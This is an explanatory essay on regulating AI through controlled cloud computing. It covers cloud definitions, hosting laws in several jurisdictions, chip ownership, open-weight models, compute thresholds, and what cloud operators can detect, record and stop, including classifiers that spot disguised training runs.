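# Private and controlled clouds as a way to confine and supervise AI

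## What a private cloud is and why a regulator might use one

A private cloud is a pool of computers reserved for a single organisation, which draws processing power and storage from it over a network as needed. Researchers and some governments have considered using private and related kinds of cloud to regulate artificial intelligence. People would train and use AI in facilities run by an operator that controls access to the machines, knows its customers, keeps records, limits what may leave and can stop the work. A regulator would then deal with both the operator and the company that builds the AI.

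The idea has two parts, confinement and supervision. Confinement means keeping data, a model or computing power inside a defined facility and limiting what may leave. Supervision means a regulator can learn what people do in the facility and make them change or stop it. Either can exist without the other. For example, a locked server room that no inspector ever enters provides confinement without supervision.

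### Kinds of cloud and cloud service

The usual definitions come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, which a customer can take up and release with little effort. Customers obtain resources without asking anyone, and the system meters what they use. The metering interests a regulator most, because an operator that bills for use already has a record of who used how much.

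Mell and Grance then sort clouds by who may use them. A private cloud serves one organisation, including its departments. A community cloud serves a group of organisations with shared concerns, such as security requirements. A public cloud is open to anyone, and a hybrid cloud links two or more separate clouds so that data and programs can move between them.

A cloud is private if only one organisation uses it. The organisation, an outside company or both may own and run the machines, on or off the organisation's premises. A hospital's private cloud could be servers it runs in its own basement, or servers in a distant data centre that a technology company runs for that hospital alone. The difference matters greatly to a regulator because the hospital is its own operator in the first case. "Controlled cloud" better describes what the regulator needs: any cloud, private or shared, whose operator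 must by law, licence or contract restrict and record what customers do in it.

Clouds also differ in how much the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing, storage and networks and installs its own software on them. With platform as a service, it runs its own programs using the provider's tools. With software as a service, it uses a finished application, such as web-based email. The customer does not control the underlying machines at any of these levels.

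AI work spreads across all of them. Training is the computation in which a model learns from data, and inference is the computation in which the finished model answers a request. The model stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere. A developer that trains a large model typically rents or owns infrastructure, while someone typing questions into a chatbot is using software as a service. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a proposed EU law, notes that large language models need high-performance computing for training, but that small ones can afterwards run on ordinary computers. Confining and supervising AI through controlled clouds is much harder when models can run outside them.

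### Two meanings of "private" and three things to confine

The NIST definition of a private cloud does not require that the customer's data be hidden from everyone else. A company that runs a private cloud for a customer controls the machines, and its administrators may be able to read what passes through them. By contrast, a customer of an ordinary shared cloud can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key, so the operator stores data it cannot read. HHS, the US health department, calls this a "no-view" service in its guidance on cloud computing for health data.

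A cloud can be private because only one customer uses it or because the operator cannot see the work, and neither implies the other. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a network company's research team, distinguishes between data staying in a given country, an institution controlling the operator and the keys, and the operator being unable to read data while a computation runs. A hospital with its own servers can have the first two while its local administrators can still read patient records.

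Encrypting stored data is not enough to keep it private from a cloud operator when an AI model uses it. Ordinary processors work on readable data, so a hospital that wants to run a model on its records has to decrypt them on the machine running the model. Special hardware can hide the data from the operator even then, though the hardware has limits. But the more completely a customer hides its work from the operator, the less a regulator can learn by asking the operator.

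A rule may be meant to keep data, model weights or computing power inside a private cloud. Data such as patient records and model weights can both be copied, and no one can recall a copy once it gets out. Computing power is different because it consists of chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that a government can physically keep chips from someone, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or models is much harder. A foreign customer can still use the chips over a network, however, so export rules for chips and rules for cloud access are separate problems. A facility may keep one of these inside but lose another. For example, patient records might stay in the facility while a researcher leaves with the weights of a model trained on them.

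### One hospital model in four places

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read patient records and advise whether a patient can receive a certain treatment. The European Commission cites systems that make this kind of assessment as an example of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act. The hospital could run the model on its own servers, in a rented private cloud, in a shared cloud where another company supplies the model as a finished service, or from downloaded weights on a doctor's laptop.

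| Where the model runs | Who can see the patient data | Who can stop the model | Whom the law reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own servers | The hospital's staff and administrators | The hospital | The hospital and the model's developer |
| Rented private cloud | The hospital and, without special hardware, the operator | The hospital or the operator | The hospital, the developer and the operator |
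| Shared cloud, model as a service | The hospital, the operator and possibly the model's supplier | The hospital, the operator or the supplier | The hospital, the developer, the operator and the supplier |
| Downloaded onto a laptop | Whoever holds the laptop | Whoever holds the laptop | The hospital and the developer, with no operator in between |

The hospital has legal duties whichever option it chooses. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, HHS lets hospitals use any type of cloud, whether public, private or hybrid, if they sign a HIPAA-compliant contract with the operator. The hospital must in any case analyse the risks to all the electronic patient data it holds, including data on laptops.

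The number of other parties a regulator can turn to does change from row to row. NIST's *Cloud Computing* (2012), an early bulletin, observed that a cloud customer keeps the ultimate responsibility for following the rules, but that the provider may be in the best position to enforce them because it has direct access to the data. HIPAA reflects this division by making an operator that stores patient data for a hospital directly liable for safeguarding it and for reporting breaches of unsecured data. HHS applies these duties even to an operator that holds only encrypted data and has no key, which is a useful precedent for putting obligations on an operator that cannot read the data it holds. But the obligations are mostly about protecting the data, and an operator without the key could not tell whether the hospital's model gives bad advice.

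The power to stop the model is more awkward than the table suggests. HHS considers it a violation for an operator to wrongly block a hospital's access to its own patient data, because an outage in medicine is itself dangerous. An AI regulator would want the operator to be able to block a customer's access on command, and would need a law specifying when this is allowed.

The operator can also bring a customer's data under foreign law. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that the US CLOUD Act lets American law enforcement demand data held by US technology companies, even when the data is stored outside the United States. A European hospital that rents from such a company therefore exposes its data to US law as well as its own country's. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development* (2026) quotes a Dutch member of the European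 Parliament on the related worry about dependence, that "someone else can switch it off".

The hospital's own servers and the rented cloud can both be private clouds under NIST's definition, but only the rented one gives the regulator an outside party to question or give orders to. Exclusive use does little for supervision, which depends mostly on having an operator that is separate from the customer and has legal duties. A shared cloud can have such an operator too.

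### Whether any law requires it

As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction appears to require AI in general to run in a private cloud. General AI laws apply to the people who make and use the systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the Union. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use their system's output in the Union, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. These rules apply whatever kind of computer the system runs on. New York's law on the most advanced models applies to those developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to DLA Piper (2025), and California's counterpart has no specific wording about activity within California. At the federal level, Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 to give the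 US government access to frontier models before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as a first federal mandate of its kind. The proposal concerns testing rather than hosting.

Russia has the nearest thing to a hosting rule. In July 2026 the Russian president signed a law that creates two categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national" (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Developers who want either status, which brings state support, must process users' requests and store data in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). From March 2027 the government may also name cases in which only such models are allowed, with a transition period until September 2032 for many existing systems.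 Other models, including foreign ones, stay legal. The law does not cover models with fewer than a billion parameters (roughly, the numbers in the weights). Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as mainly an incentive scheme, from which the drafters had dropped an earlier ban on cross-border AI. The hosting condition concerns location and ownership, so a shared cloud in Moscow under Russian ownership could meet it.

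China has gone further towards central hosting, but only for its own government offices. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) say that county-level and lower governments should in principle use the computing power and models of the government above them instead of building their own. In NIST's terms, this arrangement is closer to a community cloud than a private one.

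The European Commission published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, and Parliament is still debating it. The act would grade cloud services on four levels of sovereignty. According to *Cloud*, an article on the German site Digital-Magazin, the lowest level would require data to stay in European data centres. The third would require an operator based and controlled in the EU. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) describes these rules as governing the cloud services that public bodies buy. One article of the act would let the Commission extend the restrictions to parts of the private sector, including healthcare, and a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta is campaigning against that article. Even with that extension, the rules would address dependence on foreign suppliers, and a model could be as dangerous in a sovereign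 cloud as anywhere else.

### The argument in five premises

Regulating AI through controlled clouds is thus still mostly a proposal. The fullest statement of it is by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, who want the companies that supply computing power to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules, much as banks already do against money laundering. For the wider idea of confining and supervising AI in this way to work, five things have to be true:

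1. The AI work that matters must run in facilities a regulator can reach.
2. The operator of such a facility can see enough to judge compliance, and can stop the work.
3. The regulator can bind the operator, also abroad.
4. What people put inside the facility stays inside.
5. The gains in security and privacy outweigh the losses.

The scale of AI work is a reason to expect it to happen where a regulator can reach it. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and hardly anyone can buy or run that many unnoticed. But a model can also run on a hospital's laptop, so whether it is enough to supervise large data centres depends on which models concern the regulator. It may be enough for the few most capable models, but it won't cover every model that advises on a patient's treatment.

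How much an operator has to see depends on the rule. Heim and colleagues argue that operators could probably tell training from inference, and estimate how much computing a customer has used, from billing and technical records they largely have already. But operators cannot currently find out what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without opening the customer's code and data. An operator could therefore check a limit on the amount of computing without that access, but would need it to check a ban on training with patient records obtained without consent.

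Regulators find it hardest to bind the operator when it is also the AI developer, or when both can move abroad. Heim and colleagues avoid the word "cloud" because it names a business model, and they want the duties to cover firms that supply computing power mainly to themselves, such as Meta. Otherwise a developer could escape supervision by building its own private cloud. They also say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work would otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest.

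The fourth premise is necessary only for some purposes. If a government only wants to know who is training large models, its records remain accurate even if weights leak. But a government that wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model can't do so if even one copy exists outside the facility, however well the operator behaves.

The last premise is a judgement about the drawbacks of the approach, and advocates do not treat it as settled. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues warn that giving more parties access to sensitive information makes leaks more likely, and that central control over computing invites abuse by governments and companies. They would exempt small-scale computing from such regimes, which protects most people's privacy but also leaves the doctor's laptop unsupervised.

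## Does AI have to run where a regulator can reach it?

For now, the most capable AI models have to run where a regulator can reach them, because the chips they need sit in large data centres. Much other AI work does not, and the models that fit on a few rented machines or a laptop keep improving.

### Who owns the chips

Governments can withhold chips through export controls, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives two more reasons why computing power is suited to regulation: large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, and the number of arithmetic operations in a run is a rough but measurable indicator of what the model can do.

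Outsiders can also estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's stock from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. In January 2026 the total was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2023 that serves as the common unit. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

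The use of AI computing power is more spread out than its ownership. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and adding Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half. A regulator that supervised only the leading developers would probably miss more than half of the chips, while one that supervised the five big owners would reach most of them. This is a strong argument for supervising AI through operators, although Google and Meta are also developers and would be reporting on themselves.

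Some chips get past export controls, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, whose owners have strong reasons not to register them. Ansari also warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate chip production is ending, which would make supply harder to control.

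### Which countries host them

A state can enforce its rules most easily on its own territory, so it matters where the chips are. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is the first attempt to map the world's AI chips in public clouds. The researchers used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list all their cloud regions as of October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, and customers choose which region to rent in. For each region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) were available. They also interviewed ten experts about how the chips were distributed.

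They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 elsewhere. China's regions mostly offered the V100, a chip from 2017, so its lead is misleading. Only nine regions had the H100, then the newest chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by what their chips can be used for. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had chips suited to training, a group the researchers call the "Compute North". These states could demand an audit of the algorithm and the data before training starts on their soil. Another 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, form the "Compute South" and had only older chips, which are good enough to run finished models. They could decide which AI systems companies may run locally, but have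 much less say over how those systems are built. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert" and depend on AI that runs abroad. Rich ones may be able to buy their own machines or rely on allies, but poor ones have little prospect of influencing AI this way.

The Compute North may have less power than this suggests, because customers can leave. Lehdonvirta and colleagues themselves explain that developers can usually send a training job to the United States without much loss of performance. A Dutch audit rule might then move such jobs across the Atlantic and bind only those that have to stay, such as training on data that may not leave Europe. Running a model is harder to move, at least for voice assistants and other services that work less well when the server is far away.

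The map is also three years old, and it counts regions rather than chips. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees could or would give a figure. The census leaves out Google's own AI chips (TPUs), which are now a large part of the total. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The census also leaves out private clusters and government machines. It counted no GPUs in Finland, although the LUMI supercomputer there has 11,912. It also found none in the United Arab Emirates' three cloud regions, but export licences have since brought chip clusters to the country.

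Regulators can obtain information that data centre operators keep secret from researchers. Norway already requires operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

### Models that anyone can download

Control over large data centres does little to restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model on private machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). This freedom also has benefits, since a hospital could run such a model without sending patient data to any provider, and no provider could change the model or shut it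 down.

How much this weakens a controlled cloud depends on how far open models trail closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026, reports that language model researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the gap in days. For each open model, he starts from the day its weights were released and looks back for a publicly available closed model that had already scored at least as well on a fixed version of a benchmark index. Most leading open models came out two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open one at the time, was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. The comparison excludes stronger models that developers have not made public, so the gap to the best existing model could be wider.

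In cybersecurity, open models are further behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The two groups used different tests, so these results don't show that the gap has widened again.

Controlled clouds can keep a new capability out of general circulation for perhaps half a year. Defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses a new model can find. After that, someone will probably publish open weights for a model with the same capability. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so European and American regulators have little power to prevent this.

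Advocates of cloud supervision can reply that few people have the hardware to run the best open models. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up listed by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has 64 or more AI chips. These figures come from a Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Mozilla acknowledges in the report that most people who hold such weights can't run them, and because it campaigns for open models, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. In the same report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

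Most people who want the strongest open models must therefore rent chips or pay a company to host the model, and either way a regulator has an operator to deal with. This is a good reply for individuals and small groups. It is weaker for a company or government that can afford 64 chips, and it fails if the operator is in a country without such rules. A customer renting eight servers also wouldn't stand out in a large cloud.

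### Smaller training runs

Laws identify powerful models by the number of operations used to train them. Ansari (2026) recounts in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. California's law on frontier models also sets its threshold at 10^26.

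Those thresholds no longer match what developers do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A rule that covered only models above 10^26 would miss most of that year's releases from a leading developer. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which now looks like a step in the wrong direction.

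Kaplan was responding to a related idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants the industry to limit its speed by agreeing on a bound for pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving tasks and can make it much more capable without changing the pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.904 and 0.902, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit set between its loss and o3's would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

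Smaller training runs still need a data centre. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 would need about 3,200. A run of 10^24 would need only about 320 chips, or forty servers with eight chips each, and an operator could easily mistake it for ordinary business. As runs get smaller, therefore, regulators can no longer use compute thresholds to decide which customers to examine, even though the training still needs a data centre.

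Operators could also help with another weakness of the thresholds, their reliance on developers' own figures. According to Ansari, the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK have all used these figures with no independent technical check. An operator's billing records could provide one, as long as the training happens at one operator's facility. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that frontier-scale training may no longer need a single large data centre, and that regulators must design their rules to detect training spread across many places.

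### Capability added after training

Even a perfect record of training would leave out much of what makes a model capable. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways people improve a model after its developer finishes training it.

One way to improve a model's performance is to spend more computing on each answer. With a technique for combining repeated attempts, a small 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another is to build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools or lets several copies work together. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. A model can also gain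 from restricted assets such as classified data, though few organisations besides governments hold them.

Ansari points out that the thresholds in the EU, the United States and the UK impose no duties on inference. Ansari also suggests that a model that spends more computing on each answer might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. By the estimate above, that would reduce the number of chips needed from 32,000 to 320.

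Heavy inference also needs chips, which should keep much of it in data centres. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But someone with a single GPU can leave a small model working on a problem all night without any operator knowing.

Scaffolds are harder to confine because they are ordinary software. Once a scaffold's design is known, anyone can reproduce it and run it on a cheap computer that sends requests to a model elsewhere. If the model is closed, those requests still pass through a cloud where someone could notice misuse. If the model is open and runs on private hardware, outsiders can't observe either the scaffold or the model.

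Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold or extra inference can achieve. They accept that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best results still need a frontier model. If that is right, supervision of large data centres covers the most dangerous systems at any given time but a shrinking share of the people who could cause serious harm. Goemans and colleagues see some promise in monitoring inference in the cloud, but they aren't sure that misuse would stand out from other heavy use, or that the monitoring would be legal and affordable at the necessary scale.

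### What a controlled cloud can capture

| AI activity | Can a controlled cloud capture it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Yes, if the rules also cover developers that own their chips | It takes thousands of chips, and a few companies own most of them |
| Serving a closed model to many users | Yes | Every request goes through the data centre that holds the weights |
| Running agents built on someone else's closed model | Partly | Requests to the model pass through the cloud, but the scaffold can run anywhere |
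| Medium-sized training and adapting open models on rented chips | Partly | There is an operator, but the job looks ordinary and can move abroad |
| Running the largest open-weight models | Partly | Most users have to rent, but richer organisations can buy the servers |
| Running a small model on one's own server or laptop | No | There is no outside operator |
| Any AI work on smuggled chips or in an uncooperative country | No | The regulator can't give the operator orders |

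The "yes" rows apply only if the data centre is in a country willing and able to enforce such rules, which excludes most of the Compute South and all of the Compute Desert.

Some AI does not have to run where a regulator can reach it. A hospital, for example, can run a small open model on its own server. To supervise that model through a cloud, a regulator would first have to forbid the hospital from using its own hardware, and then send inspectors to check.

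## What a cloud operator can see and stop

A cloud operator knows who pays for its machines and how many chips each customer uses, and it can usually tell whether a large job is training a model. It doesn't know what data the model is trained on or what the customer wants to use it for. It can cut off any customer, though laws rarely specify when it should. All this assumes that the operator and the AI developer are different companies, but for some leading developers they are the same.

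### Four roles for an operator

Heim and colleagues give the operator four roles. As a securer, it protects data and model weights from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used which machines and how much. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether they are doing what they claim to do. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. Airlines already play all four roles in aviation security. They follow security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

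Operators are more ready for some roles than others. Their security will probably stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly not a state's hackers. Record keeping is easy because operators already need most of the records for billing. Verifying takes more effort, because someone has to check, for example, that a customer who declares ten small training jobs isn't running one big one. Heim and colleagues would leave most of the records with the operator, which would pass them on when the law demands it or when a customer seems to be breaking a rule. They think regulators might want a report on every very large training run.

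They also read operators' privacy policies and interviewed six of the companies to find out what information an operator has to work with.

| Information | Does the operator collect it already? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use of the cluster, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job probably becomes less efficient |
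| How busy each machine's chips and memory are | Some operators do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The customer's code and data | No, by design | The operator would first have to look inside |

What the operator can measure also depends on the type of rental. In most rentals, the operator's software runs underneath the customer's and can take readings from each machine. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the machine, but the operator still controls the network.

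### Checking who the customer is

Customers' descriptions of themselves are the least reliable information in the table. Heim and colleagues still think identity checks would work for customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, because there are few of them. An operator could treat each one as a bank treats a high-risk client, and commission a report on who ultimately owns and controls the company. It couldn't do that for everyone who rents a server, and AI has made convincing fake documents easier to produce.

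Ansari is a little more cautious and rates customer checks as feasible in the near term rather than ready now. Any operator can do them on its own, but a customer it turns away can go to another operator or split its work among several, and nobody tracks the total across them.

The checks also work better for training than for inference. A company that wants to train a large model signs up to use thousands of chips for weeks. Ansari points out that inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often from programs instead of people. An operator may know who holds the account but not who is behind a given request.

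### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips differently. During inference, a model processes text in a forward pass to answer a request. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as just processing it. A large training run also keeps thousands of chips at a fairly constant load. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little traffic to the internet.

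In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that operators could probably recognise large jobs of both kinds, based partly on evidence from a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Researchers had trained it on readings from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, and it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But in such studies, researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

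Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected when customers try to hide it. They carried out 1,404 runs of AI and other jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, recording nine readings every second that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to any code, data or weights.

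They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier to catch them. When training ran on several chips, the improved classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even with a new kind of disguise. This is encouraging for operators, since large models need many chips, but the biggest machines in the experiment had eight chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands of times as many. The classifier did worst against people who had studied an earlier version of it, catching between 43% and 87% of their new disguises.

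False alarms may be a bigger nuisance than disguises. The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, an operator running 10,000 ordinary jobs would wrongly flag about 300. To reduce false alarms, Heim and colleagues suggest looking only at customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, asking them to declare what they are doing, and investigating when the readings don't fit the declaration.

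Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then uses the results to update the weights, which is training. Heim and colleagues' favourable assessment covers pretraining and inference but not this mixture, although reinforcement learning now contributes a lot to what models can do.

### Counting the operations

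An operator can estimate how much computing a customer has used by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, the total is

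10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

If the customer used all of this to train one model, the model would be above the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and below California's 10^26.

The customer's bill shows the number of chips and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. The operator has to guess only the utilisation, and in this example the guess hardly matters, because the customer would pass 10^25 operations at any utilisation above 13% and would reach only 7.7 × 10^25 even at full speed. The number format matters more. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the customer could in theory pass 10^26, though only at an improbable 65% utilisation.

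When a run is closer to a threshold, the assumptions can determine whether the estimate falls above or below it. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed given above, the formula gives about 38,000. A law that relied on such counts would have to specify which speeds and utilisation rates operators should use.

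The formula also gives only an upper limit for any single job. In the same three months, the 10,000 chips could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or run a model that answers questions. An operator can narrow down the possibilities by measuring traffic between machines to see which ones are working together, and by reading counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they carry out.

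Counters are less useful against someone who wants to cheat. Ansari notes that chip makers designed the existing ones for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari rates billing records as usable today but lists tamper-resistant counting on the chip among the methods that still need research, citing an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to reach enough chips.

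A customer can also stay under a threshold by training a model partly with one operator and partly with another. To catch this, Heim and colleagues want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total. The customer in the example does about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, fast enough to reach 10^25 in 29 days. If it leaves after ten days, its rate would still raise concern even though its total would look harmless. Someone would still have to compare the two operators' records, and sharing customer information between competitors may raise antitrust problems.

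In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected splitting to be impractical for the next generation of models. They assumed that the threshold would be set slightly above existing models and that the next generation would need about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to find more than ten large operators. That argument looks weaker now, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 without any splitting.

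### What the records leave out

Suppose two customers each rent 10,000 chips for 90 days, one to train a model to forecast the weather and the other to train a model on the genetic sequences of viruses. Their bills could be identical. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set special reporting duties for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but according to Heim and colleagues, an operator could not have checked such a report without looking at the customer's data.

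Contracts generally let operators access customers' data only with permission, to keep the machines working or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable, and customers with trade secrets or patient records would surely agree. The researchers put more hope in hardware that could let a customer prove a single fact about its training without revealing the rest.

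The records also show little about what a model is for. A hospital's treatment adviser and a program that writes advertisements could run on the same kind of server for the same number of hours. The records don't show what a model can do either. Finding out requires testing the model, but an operator that rents out chips normally has no access to it, and the operation count is a poor substitute for testing.

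Cloud operators' records could help enforce a duty to register large training runs, but not most of the other rules in laws such as the EU AI Act.

### Cutting a customer off

Operators can stop work much more easily than they can understand it. Heim and colleagues rate blocking an account as highly feasible, since operators control both the machines and the software that assigns them, and already block accounts. An operator could also slow a job down, hold it for review, or refuse to provide thousands of chips until the customer proves it has notified the government.

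An operator that can't look inside the machines it rents out doesn't know which model is running, so to stop one model it may have to shut down everything in the account. If a hospital ran a banned model and several permitted ones on the same rented machines, it could lose all of them at once.

The operator also needs to know when it may act. Under the US rules proposed in 2024, the government could have told operators to block foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it would have had no explicit power to make them stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The rules did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues call for new legal powers, a direct line between regulators and operators, and a way for customers to appeal.

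### The US plan to identify foreign customers

The United States got as far as drafting some of these duties. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American companies that sell infrastructure as a service to verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers abroad were renting American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers that train powerful models.

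The department combined the two in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. According to the National Law Review, the rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up customer identification programmes. It would also have let the department restrict access to American cloud services for certain foreign people or whole countries.

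The proposed reporting duty covered foreign customers training large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". According to FedScoop, a report would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, which an operator already has. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commerce Secretary was to set the technical criteria for which models counted later, so cloud companies could not yet tell which jobs they would have to report.

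The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment on the proposed rule, which then seems to have stalled. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the mandate for the reports on AI training. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the document. As of December 2026, the department appears to have neither completed nor withdrawn the rule.

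Ansari treats the 2023 order as a functional precedent for customer checks and as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is workable. That seems too generous, because the rule requiring cloud companies to carry out the checks never took effect, so nobody knows how well the checks would have worked.

Customer checks have since returned through export controls. Under the US export rule of November 2026, chip exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

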